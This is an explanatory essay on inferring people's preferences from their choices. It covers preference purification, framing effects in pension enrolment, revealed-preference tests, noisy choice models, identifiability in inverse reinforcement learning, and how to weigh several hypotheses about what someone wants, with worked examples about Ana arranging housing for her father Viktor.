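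The rejoinder also makes three general criticisms. Psychologists can explain both of Joe's choices by what he was paying attention to, and calling one of them correct adds nothing to the explanation. Economists who purify preferences define errors as departures from correct reasoning, but don't say what reasoning would produce consistent preferences. Finally, correct reasoning may leave several rankings equally acceptable, so a reversal doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

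Regret can still be useful to an agent who checks for it after either choice. If Viktor always regrets picking the third-floor flat and never regrets picking the ground-floor one, Ana has some evidence that the ground-floor flat suits him better. If he regrets whichever flat he picks, his regrets contradict each other just as his choices do.

A later defence of purification appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however the person arrived at them. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes fit together but otherwise differed as little as possible from his actual ones. This doesn't require a rational Joe to exist already inside the real one. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and knows that the choice is his, then his intention to take the cake doesn't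 fit with his other attitudes. Replacing it with an intention to take the fruit would fix this with only a small change.

The difficulty is that several repairs may be equally small. In the circle of three flats, reversing any one choice gives a consistent ranking. Reversing the choice of large over medium puts the medium flat on top, reversing small over large puts the large one on top, and reversing medium over small puts the small one on top.

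Thoma's *The precision fallacy* turns this into a general objection. Thoma grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, since those who don't can lose money by repeatedly paying to switch. But this doesn't mean that a person with vague wishes already has one set of consistent preferences for an economist to discover. The theory of rational choice and the person's own attitudes may not settle how to make those wishes precise. An economist who makes them precise anyway can end up correcting choices that were never against the person's interests, and will probably favour a value such as health. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to favour health, but says economists who do so should admit they are no longer just deferring to the person.

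Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, reach a similar conclusion from axioms. They identify four axioms behind economists' definitions of welfare:

- normative individualism
- behavioural context-independence, which concerns people's actual choices
- normative context-independence, which concerns the preferences that economists should respect
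- consumer sovereignty

The approaches differ mainly in whether they use normative context-independence or consumer sovereignty to get from what people choose to what economists should respect. Purification needs normative context-independence, which is hard to justify once people's actual choices depend on context. The paper concludes that it *might* be impossible to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones, a weaker claim than the impossibility result in its subtitle. Inference may still be possible in particular cases, such as the energy tariffs, where economists can use an outside measure to identify the mistake.

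### Giving people more to choose from

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, would stop ranking options by people's preferences. He proposed an opportunity criterion in 2004 and defended it at length in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). As Thoma describes the criterion, a person's welfare increases whenever they can choose everything they could before and something more. Sugden addresses his recommendations to each citizen, not to a planner who looks after them, and argues that every citizen can see that they have a continuing interest in having more opportunity.

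The criterion gives Ana a good reason to keep both flats available until Viktor can choose for himself. It helps her much less if the landlord wants an answer by six and she can keep only one. Neither flat alone is a larger set of options than the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

Having more options can also lead people to choose nothing. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. By Sugden's criterion, the second situation is better because strawberry is still available. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this person's choices don't establish whether strawberry jam is better than nothing.

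Thoma's 2020 paper argues that Sugden's criticism of purification doesn't justify going this far. On Thoma's view, people have underlying desires about the features of their options, such as company, a view or easy stairs, and combine them into a preference only when they have to choose. Choosing the same option under every frame suggests that their desires clearly favour it. If their choice changes with the frame, their desires may not be precise enough to settle it. This justifies Bernheim and Rangel's rule without assuming a hidden, consistent ranking.

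Thoma still has a worry about the rule, which lets an agent correct a person's mistakes about how to get what they want. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also defer when they are wrong about the means. For Ana, the reading supports leaving the choice between the flats to Viktor if there is time. If there isn't, either flat may be a reasonable choice on his behalf, but she shouldn't claim to have found the one he really prefers.

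### Learning from people who choose consistently

An employer or housing association often sees each person choose only once, so it can't tell whose choices would have changed under another frame. Goldin and Reck (2018) developed a method for this situation in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* and applied it to pensions.

Suppose 40% of new employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in. The firm then starts enrolling new employees automatically and lets them opt out, and 90% stay in. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

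- The default affects what employees do, but not whether they want to be in the plan.
- The employees hired under the two defaults are alike in other ways.
- Anyone who would do the same thing under both defaults wants what they choose.
- Nobody moves against the default, for example by joining only when they have to opt in.

The 40% who opted in would then have stayed in if the firm had enrolled them, and the 10% who opted out would have stayed out if they had needed to opt in. So 40% + 10% = 50% of employees choose consistently, and the other half follow the default. Of the consistent employees, 40 ÷ 50 = 80% want to enrol.

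If some people do move against the default, the 80% is too low. Suppose 5% of employees always do the opposite of what the default encourages. They are counted in both the 40% who opt in and the 10% who opt out. Without them, 35% of employees consistently enrol and 5% consistently decline, so 35 ÷ 40 = 87.5% of the consistent employees want to enrol.

Even when nobody does this, the 80% applies only to the consistent half. The share of *all* employees who want to enrol is 40% + 0.5 × *s*, where *s* is the share among those who follow the default. Since *s* can range from 0 to 100%, the total can range from 40% to 90%. The total is 80% only if the followers want to enrol at the same rate as the consistent employees. This could easily be false, for instance if people who care little about pensions are also less likely to fill in a form.

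Making the default easier to resist can reveal more about the employees who follow it. Suppose a simpler form raises opt-in enrolment from 40% to 50%, and raises the share who opt out of automatic enrolment from 10% to 20%. Consistent employees now make up 70% of the total, up from 50%. Only half of the newly consistent employees want the plan, which is a reason not to apply the earlier 80% to everyone. This inference is sound only if the form makes it easier for employees to act on their preferences without changing those preferences, and if it makes nobody less consistent.

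Goldin and Reck tested the method on records from a large American health care and insurance firm, which Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had first studied in 2001. In April 1998 the firm stopped asking new employees to opt in to its 401(k), a workplace pension, and began enrolling them automatically at 3% of salary. Enrolment was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of these wanted to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about the other employees' preferences.

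| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want to enrol | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want to enrol no more often than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want to enrol as often as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They match consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
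| Within each such group, only those with little at stake follow the default | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The records suggest that the 77.7% figure does not apply to everyone. Groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who wanted to enrol, and the best-paid employees were much more consistent than the worst-paid and much more likely to want to enrol. If people who follow the default want the plan less often, as this pattern suggests, the true share for the whole workforce is below 77.7%. The lower limit is 49.1% if nobody chose the opposite of the default because it was the default, and 35% without that assumption.

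The method can't detect a bias that affects people under both defaults. If some employees stay out of the plan either way because they are too impatient to save, it counts their impatience as a preference. Goldin and Reck found some evidence that employees had a more sensible reason for staying out. Employees had to remain at the firm for two years to keep its contributions, and groups whose members tended to leave sooner were also less likely to want the plan.

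Such estimates matter because American law now requires most 401(k) plans set up after 2022 to enrol new employees automatically, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*. But wanting to join a plan isn't the same as wanting to save more over a lifetime, and automatic enrolment raises long-run saving much less than it raises enrolment. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income across nine 401(k) plans. Many employees left their firms, often before they could keep all of the employer's contributions, and withdrew much of what they had saved.

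## Inferring preferences from behaviour

The pension method estimates a single yes-or-no preference for employees who each chose once. An agent that has observed many of a person's choices can try to infer a whole utility function. Ana, for example, has watched her father make choices all her life, and a program on a phone can record thousands of its user's choices. The methods for inferring a utility function differ mainly in how they assume preferences lead to choices.

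### Testing whether any utility function fits

Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, and he offered a method for studying shoppers this way. If Viktor buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another, he reveals that he likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have cost less, he reveals that he strictly prefers the first, because he could have bought the second and had money left for something extra.

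| | Price of a coffee | Price of a pastry | What he bought | What he paid | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 coffee, 2 pastries | £5 | £4 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 coffees, 1 pastry | £5 | £4 |

Each week, Viktor turned down the other week's basket even though it cost £1 less than the one he bought. If he always likes having more and his tastes stayed the same, his choices imply that he strictly prefers each basket to the other, so no utility function fits both weeks.

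In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that such cycles are the only obstacle. A continuous and increasing utility function fits a record of purchases if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict step, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain. A cycle can run through many baskets, so a computer usually does the checking. It looks for a utility *u* for each week's basket and a positive number λ for each week, which is roughly the value of an extra pound that week, such that for every pair of weeks *s* and *t*:

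u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket *s* at week *t*'s prices − amount spent in week *t*)

If such numbers exist, they give a utility function that fits the purchases. If they don't, the agent can measure how badly the purchases fail. The usual index is the largest fraction *e* for which multiplying every budget by *e* removes the contradictions. For Viktor's receipts *e* is 0.8, because with a budget of £4 he would have no money left after buying the other basket. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), purchases that pass the test always score 1, but purchases that fail can also score 1 when a basket costs exactly as much as the budget. A high score also doesn't give the agent a good utility function. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that minimising the measures of error behind such indices usually fails to produce a best-fitting one.

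Ana may also learn very little from purchases that pass the test. Suppose Viktor had instead bought two coffees and a pastry in week 1 and one coffee and two pastries in week 2, paying £4 each time. In both weeks the other basket would have cost £5, so £4 would not have bought it. The purchases are consistent, but Ana can't tell which basket he likes better. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out that whenever purchases leave two baskets unranked, the data fit a preference for either one.

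### Allowing for noise

Afriat's test treats every purchase as a deliberate choice of the best basket, so a single slip can produce a contradiction. Noisy choice models assume instead that people choose better options more often but not always. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each option a positive strength and set the probability that someone prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. The psychologist Duncan Luce extended this to larger sets of options in 1959. If the strength of an option is the exponential of its utility *u* times a number β, the probability of choosing option *a* is

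P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × u(b)) over every option *b* on offer

The noise parameter β is zero for someone who chooses at random. Higher values mean less noise, despite the parameter's name, and when β is very high the person almost always picks the best option.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1974 by assuming instead that people always choose what is best for them, but partly for reasons the observer can't see and has to treat as random. Which interpretation is right affects what Ana should do. If Viktor usually takes the train to visit his sister but flies one time in eight, the flights may be mistakes, in which case Ana should always book the train. On McFadden's interpretation, he had a reason to fly on those days, perhaps engineering work on the line, and she should find out what it was.

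Suppose Ana has two hypotheses about these trips, which she thinks equally likely. On the train hypothesis, the train has a utility of 2 and the flight 0. On the flight hypothesis, the train has a utility of 0 and the flight 1. With β = 1, the train hypothesis gives Viktor a probability of exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + 1) = 88% of taking the train. The flight hypothesis gives him 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1)) = 27%. If he takes the train, Bayes' rule gives the train hypothesis a new probability of

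0.5 × 0.88 ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 77%

A second train trip raises it to 91%. Ana learns much more slowly if she thinks Viktor chooses carelessly:

| Noise parameter β | Chance of train, train hypothesis | Chance of train, flight hypothesis | Train hypothesis after one train trip | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 77% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 48% | 54% | 57% |

With β = 0.1, she would need to see sixteen train trips in a row to reach 91%.

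It might seem that Ana could learn β itself by watching for long enough, but the utilities get in the way. The formula implies that

ln(P(train) ÷ P(flight)) = β × (u(train) − u(flight))

so Viktor's choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in utility. If he takes the train 88% of the time, the product is 2. He could be a careful chooser (β = 1) with a difference of 2, or a careless one (β = 0.1) with a difference of 20. Both would make exactly the same choices with the same probabilities, however long Ana watched.

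This does no harm if β is the same for everything Viktor does, because changing it only changes the unit of his utility function. But suppose he also picks soup over salad 88% of the time and gives lunch a tenth of the attention he gives travel. His preference for soup is then ten times as strong as his preference for the train. If Ana assumed equal attention, she would think the two were equally strong and might book a trip that suited him badly.

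Another well-known weakness of Luce's model is that it makes the ratio between the probabilities of two options independent of the other options available. Suppose Viktor is equally likely to take the train or the plane, and a second company starts running identical trains. The model predicts that he will now fly a third of the time. More plausibly, he still flies half the time and divides his train trips evenly between the companies. With β = 1, an agent fitting the model to those trips would set the utility of flying 0.69 above that of taking either train, although Viktor likes them equally.

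### Behaviour over time

Many actions only make sense as steps towards something else. Viktor walks uphill through the park every morning, and an agent that treated each step as a separate choice might conclude that he likes hills. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the whole sequence. The method needs the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also needs a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, and multiplies a reward by γ once for each step the person has to wait for it.

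In the original version, Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts perfectly and looked for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best possible. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because every behaviour then scores the same. To avoid such answers, they preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a Bayesian version in 2007. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities after each action, as Ana did after each trip. As before, the chance of an action depends exponentially on its value, but the value is now the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking the action and then acting optimally.

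Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy version in 2008. It assumes the person's behaviour is as random as possible while still matching certain features of what the program observed, such as the average time spent on hills. A later form of the model also allows for mistakes the person might make further on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect traveller might take the connections, but someone who sometimes makes mistakes has good reason to go direct.

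### Reward functions that fit equally well

Even with the right model of the chooser and unlimited data, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose Viktor walks from home to the park and, one step later, on to the café, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Now suppose we add 9 to his reward for reaching the park and subtract 10 for leaving it in any direction. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the gain. Viktor would take the same walk whether he only wanted coffee or also liked arriving at the park and disliked leaving it.

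Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999 and called it potential shaping. It assigns any number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* to

R′ = R + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else. Researchers often choose between such reward functions by convention, for instance by giving one action a reward of zero in every state. This selects a single reward function but adds no information about what Viktor wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the conventions that econometricians and machine-learning researchers use.

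Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions each common kind of data can't distinguish. If a person's choices follow the noisy model, two kinds of change to the reward function can't affect those choices. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

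| | Reward if on time | Reward if late | Average when 90% are on time | Average when 50% are on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes punctual trains | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Doesn't mind | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Loves delays | 0 | 90 | 9 | 45 |

At present, Viktor would take the train equally often in all three cases. Skalse and Abate prove that such ties are harmless if the agent uses the reward function in the same setting it learned it in, because all the tied functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. But if half the trains start running late, an agent that had chosen the reward function in the last row would keep booking trains for Viktor. Skalse and colleagues show that no such guarantee is possible when the probabilities change in this way.

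### Why mistakes can reveal more

If Viktor always takes the train, Ana can't tell whether he slightly prefers it or would do almost anything to avoid flying. If he takes it 88% of the time, she can calculate that the difference in utility is 2 ÷ β. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds when people compare two courses of events, so noisy comparisons reveal how far apart the options are as well as their order, which is all that perfect comparisons reveal. Ana needs to know these distances whenever outcomes are uncertain, as when she decides whether to hold out for Mill Street. But the calculation works only if the noise has the assumed form. Perfect choosers can also reveal the distances if the agent offers them gambles, as Ana did to place the ground-floor flat at 0.6.

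Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, found a way to learn these distances from noisy choosers without knowing β. For example, an app might suggest routes to drivers who can delay one another. It announces how likely each combination of suggestions is, privately suggests a route to each driver, and records which routes they take. Each driver can use their own suggestion to estimate where the others will go. A perfect driver then takes the best route, while a noisy one may take any route at least as good as the suggested one, but takes better routes more often.

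If the app repeats a suggestion, it can eventually observe every route that a noisy driver considers at least as good as the suggested one. It can then adjust the probabilities until one of these routes stops being an improvement. The driver is then indifferent between that route and the suggested one, so what they would gain by switching in one kind of traffic offsets what they would lose in another. Each round of the search halves the remaining range, so ten more rounds make the answer about a thousand times more precise. In almost all games where no action is always at least as good as another, this determines each driver's utilities except for the unit and a constant for each combination of what the others do, and the constants don't affect anyone's choice of route.

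Perfect drivers show only their best route, so their choices don't reveal how they compare two routes that are both worse than a third. Alanqary and colleagues construct two games with a four-action player whose utilities truly differ between the games but who responds identically to every possible suggestion. The noisy drivers in their model never choose a route worse than the suggested one, but real drivers miss turnings, and the app would count some of the resulting routes as improvements.

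### Watching someone who is still learning

So far we have assumed that the person already knows what they like. If Viktor moves to the flat by the clinic, he will try several cafés before he finds a favourite, and his early visits will be poor evidence of his preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees what such a person does but not how much they enjoy it. What the observer can find out depends on how the person learns.

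The weakest assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the observer can do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's latest choice is the best option. Over any period, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the learner's own loss. But no method can reliably recover how much the learner likes each option. Someone who soon settles on one café would behave the same whether they found the others almost as good or much worse.

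The observer can learn more if the learner's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time and their choices stay noisy in the way Luce's model describes. If β is known and the observer fixes the total of the rewards, averaging the choices over a long period then recovers each reward. For example, if Viktor ends up choosing three cafés 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and β = 1, the first café's reward is higher than the second's by ln(60 ÷ 30) = 0.69 and higher than the third's by ln(60 ÷ 10) = 1.79. His early experiments matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that stronger guarantees are possible for predicting this kind of learner's choices.

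### Separating preferences from irrationality

All these methods assume something about how well the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't learn both the person's preferences and their irrationality from behaviour alone.

We can describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose Viktor visits Ana every Sunday. He may enjoy the visits and choose sensibly, or he may hate them and always choose what he likes least. He may also not care and visit out of habit. All three explanations predict every visit, and watching him in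 other settings won't rule any of them out.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function, and argue in three steps that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. Describing the behaviour therefore takes hardly more code than describing the simplest pair that fits.
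2. A little more code turns the behaviour into an absurd pair. One absurd pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another has no rewards at all and a planner that simply repeats the behaviour. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
3. A realistic pair also has to specify the person's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and for wine. That information takes extra code, so the realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

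Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They state the third as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people's judgements of rationality are complicated and changeable. They also prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

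The mistake could cause a large loss. Whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Ana makes one when she takes her father's swearing on the platform as a sign that he wanted to catch the train. The result shows that an agent can't learn preferences without any such assumptions, but it doesn't establish the minimum number it needs.

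### When the model of the person is wrong

Any workable model of how people choose will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate's results on the noisy model are mixed. If only the agent's β is wrong, enough data still leads it to a reward function that correctly ranks all ways of behaving. Models that assume perfect choice don't tolerate any error.

Even a slightly wrong discount factor can do much more damage. In the park example, the gain and the loss cancelled at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.91, the loss counts for slightly more, and going through the park lowers Viktor's total reward by 0.01 × Φ. That is only 0.1 when Φ is 10, but 100 when Φ is 10,000, and his behaviour at γ = 0.9 fits both values equally well. An agent that learned the reward function with Φ = 10,000 and then planned with γ = 0.91 would accept almost any other loss to keep him out of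 the park. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model guarantees even a roughly correct answer if the discount factor is at all wrong. The same is true if the agent is wrong about the probabilities that connect actions to results.

These are worst cases, and assuming that rewards are moderate in size would exclude the most extreme ones. Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors, but they note that their proof uses the unusual case of people who hardly care what happens. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, who found that wrong models can lead to large errors but better models reduce them.

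People also don't seem to use a constant discount factor. Experiments suggest they discount hyperbolically, and so are especially impatient about the near future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising, one step after joining, gives a reward of −16, followed by 30 a step later. A reward *t* steps away has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + *t*). Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1, so going home looks better.

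Three people with the same reward function can behave differently when deciding whether to join a gym. The first joins and keeps to the plan to exercise. The second joins without foreseeing a change of mind, and never goes. The third foresees the change of mind and never joins. An agent that assumed constant discounting might conclude that the third person doesn't care about getting fit.

Knowing exactly how people discount isn't always enough to infer their preferences, either. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, hyperbolic discounters who behave identically can have reward functions for which different actions are best under constant discounting. If Ana wanted to plan for her father as though he were more patient than he is, she might not be able to tell what to do from his choices alone.

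False beliefs cause similar errors. Viktor still walks down Mill Street hoping to meet friends who have moved away. An agent that assumed he knew they had gone might infer that he loves the street itself. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of such ambiguity from what the observed party wants to what it believes about the world. An agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. If Viktor took the train because every flight was full, his choice is no evidence of whether he likes flying. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Dragan showed that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

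### Signs of a wrong model, and evidence that helps

When a program has the wrong model of how a person chooses, the error usually isn't obvious. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be the person's own. The program therefore has to test its model, ideally by predicting choices that it didn't use to fit the model.

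| Sign | Possible cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases contain a cycle | A slip, a change of taste or the way someone described the options | The same choice again, under a different description |
| Wrong predictions all lean the same way | A bias, or something about the options that the agent has missed | What was different about those occasions |
| The best-fitting β differs between kinds of choice | More attention to some choices than others | Choices that trade one kind of thing against the other |
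| Estimates shift when a near-duplicate option appears | Luce's assumption about ratios is false | Choices with and without the duplicate |
| A slightly different discount factor reverses the agent's plan | The behaviour doesn't settle the question | Choices with different delays |
| Predictions fail after a move or a change of routine | False beliefs, or a reward function that fits only the old setting | Behaviour in several settings, and what the person believed in each |

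An agent that predicts a person's behaviour well may still be wrong about their preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs also predict the observed behaviour perfectly. Watching the person in several different environments can reduce the ambiguity between reward functions, as Skalse and colleagues point out, but only if the agent is right about how the person chooses. To check whether it is right about this, the agent needs other evidence, such as what the person says they were trying to do or which choices they later regret. It could also ask them directly what they want, watch them deliberately demonstrate it, or compare them with many other people, but each of these methods requires its own assumptions.

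Sometimes an ordinary disruption provides evidence of what a person wants. If Viktor's usual café closes for repairs and he goes to a nearer one, he probably wants the coffee. If he walks the usual route anyway, he could want the exercise, although in the first few days he could also be walking it out of habit.

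## Choosing and asking while preferences are uncertain

Even after years of watching her father, Viktor, Ana may have more than one theory about what he wants. He will need two weeks of convalescence before he can move into any flat, and Ana has to book somewhere for him to stay. Since his wife died, he has sometimes looked for company and sometimes avoided it. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance he would want company for these two weeks and a 40% chance he would want quiet. She has found three places.

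| | If he wants company (60%) | If he wants quiet (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: busy convalescent home | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: cottage on his own | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C: small guest house | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Each of the first two columns is a utility function that Viktor might have. Weighting them by their probabilities gives the home an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The guest house has the highest expected utility, although Viktor would not rank it first under either function.

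Compromises like this are common because an option that is very good under one hypothesis is often bad under another. If Ana books the home and her father wants quiet, he loses 10 points compared with his favourite. If she books the guest house, he loses only 3 points whichever he wants. The guest house is the best choice when the chance that he wants company is between 30% and 70%. But a compromise has to be fairly good to beat the alternatives. If the guest house were worth only 5 points to him, Ana should book the home.

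### The scale problem

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so Ana could multiply every number in the "quiet" column by ten without changing the preferences it describes. The cottage would then be worth 100 and the guest house 70. The expected utilities would be 6 for the home, 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the cottage and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 70 = 32.2 for the guest house. Ana would book the cottage, even though she had learned nothing new about her father.

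Boutilier (2003) points out that any decision based on averaging over possible utility functions is sensitive in this way to how the functions are written. The choice of zero doesn't affect Ana's decision, since adding 5 to the whole "quiet" column would raise all three expected utilities by 2. The problem is the choice of unit, because Ana needs an exchange rate between a point in one column and a point in the other.

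She doesn't need to know it exactly. If we multiply the "quiet" column by *k*, the guest house is the best choice for any *k* between about 0.64 and 3.5. The home is best below that range, and the cottage is best above it. Ana could avoid the problem by acting only on the more likely hypothesis, which requires no common scale. But she would then book the home even if she were only 51% sure that her father wanted company, no matter how much he would hate it there if he wanted quiet.

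### Fixing the range or the variance

One remedy is to give the worst option a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 in each column. Economists call this the zero-one rule. The three places then have expected utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, and multiplying a column by ten beforehand doesn't change these numbers. The rule assumes that Viktor has as much at stake if he wants quiet as if he wants company. This may be false, because a man who wants quiet after an operation could find a busy home unbearable, while a man who wants company might only be a little bored in a cottage.

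Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalising the columns' variance instead. Variance depends on how far every number in a column is from the column's average, not only on the two extremes. To do this, Ana divides each column by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Both columns contain a 0, a 7 and a 10, so both have a standard deviation of 4.2 and the guest house wins again.

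On a longer list, the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose Ana finds twenty more places. If Viktor wants company, he would give them all a 4. If he wants quiet, he would give ten of them a 10 and the other ten a 0. The range of each column is still 10, so Ana would still book the guest house under the zero-one rule. But the standard deviation is now 1.6 in the "company" column and 4.9 in the "quiet" column. Equalising the standard deviations shrinks the "quiet" numbers to about a third of their size relative to the "company" numbers. The guest house falls to about 5.1 while the home stays at 6, so Ana would book the home.

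Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors regard this kind of adjustment as an advantage. They write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same mathematical form. In their example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a theory whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that sorts nearly all acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids every lie. If she scales both theories to the same range, one lie counts as much under the second as ten billion lives of agony under the first. She would have to tell the truth even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

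They argue that equally probable theories should have equal influence, and give two mathematical arguments that this means equal variance. The first measures a utility function's influence by its distance from the nearest "flat" function, one that rates every option the same and so has no effect on the choice. If we plot each function as a point, with one coordinate per option, the straight-line distance is proportional to the function's standard deviation, so equal distance requires equal variance. Other ways of measuring distance lead to the zero-one rule or to a third method, based on how far the options' utilities lie from their median.

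The second argument concerns how much choices improve, according to a theory, when that theory becomes slightly more probable. Under several assumptions about which choices and rival theories are likely, this improvement is the same for every theory only if all the theories have the same variance.

The paper also discusses the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The objection is strong in Ana's case because her two hypotheses are both about her father, and neither has a claim to be treated fairly. Equalising the columns, which gives the hypotheses equal influence, is a reasonable default if she knows nothing about the exchange rate. But if she has evidence that he would suffer more from noise than from loneliness, equalising ignores it.

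Both methods can also give odd results when the list of options changes. Ana would choose the guest house if all three options were available, but suppose someone else takes the cottage. If Viktor wants company, he prefers the home to the guest house by 3 points, and if he wants quiet, he prefers the guest house by 7. With two options left, each method rescales these gaps to the same size, so Ana follows the likelier hypothesis, that he wants company, and books the home. Her choice changes even though she would not have chosen the cottage.

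With three hypotheses about a person's ranking, the recommendations can even form a cycle. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for Z, Y, X (best first), 30% for X, Z, Y and 30% for Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, any method based only on the available options recommends Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore prefer to equalise the variance over all the choices a person might face. A decision can then matter more under one hypothesis than under another. But to use this method, Ana would have to know how these three places compare with everything else her father might choose between. They concede that this version is much harder to use, and say they aim to define the correct choice rather than provide a practical procedure.

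### Building both hypotheses from one unit

In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed a way to avoid comparing separate theories. Someone who is unsure what is right would assign probabilities directly to hypotheses about how valuable each option is, without asking which theory each hypothesis comes from. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the hypotheses still need a common unit. He imagines someone deciding whether to eat fish who finds one value function endorsed by the philosopher Peter Singer and another by W. D. Ross. Even if this person ignores the theories behind the functions, they have no reason to think that a unit of value is the same size in both.

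Aboodi thinks Carr's proposal can work if one person builds all the hypotheses from the same unit. In his example, Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish and is torn between two intuitions about animals. She first assumes that animal suffering hardly matters, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and keeps the same unit. Avoiding the fish is still −1, because she still misses the meal, but eating it is now −6. She thinks both assumptions are equally likely, so eating the fish has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −6 = −2.5. Avoiding it has a value of −1, so she should avoid it.

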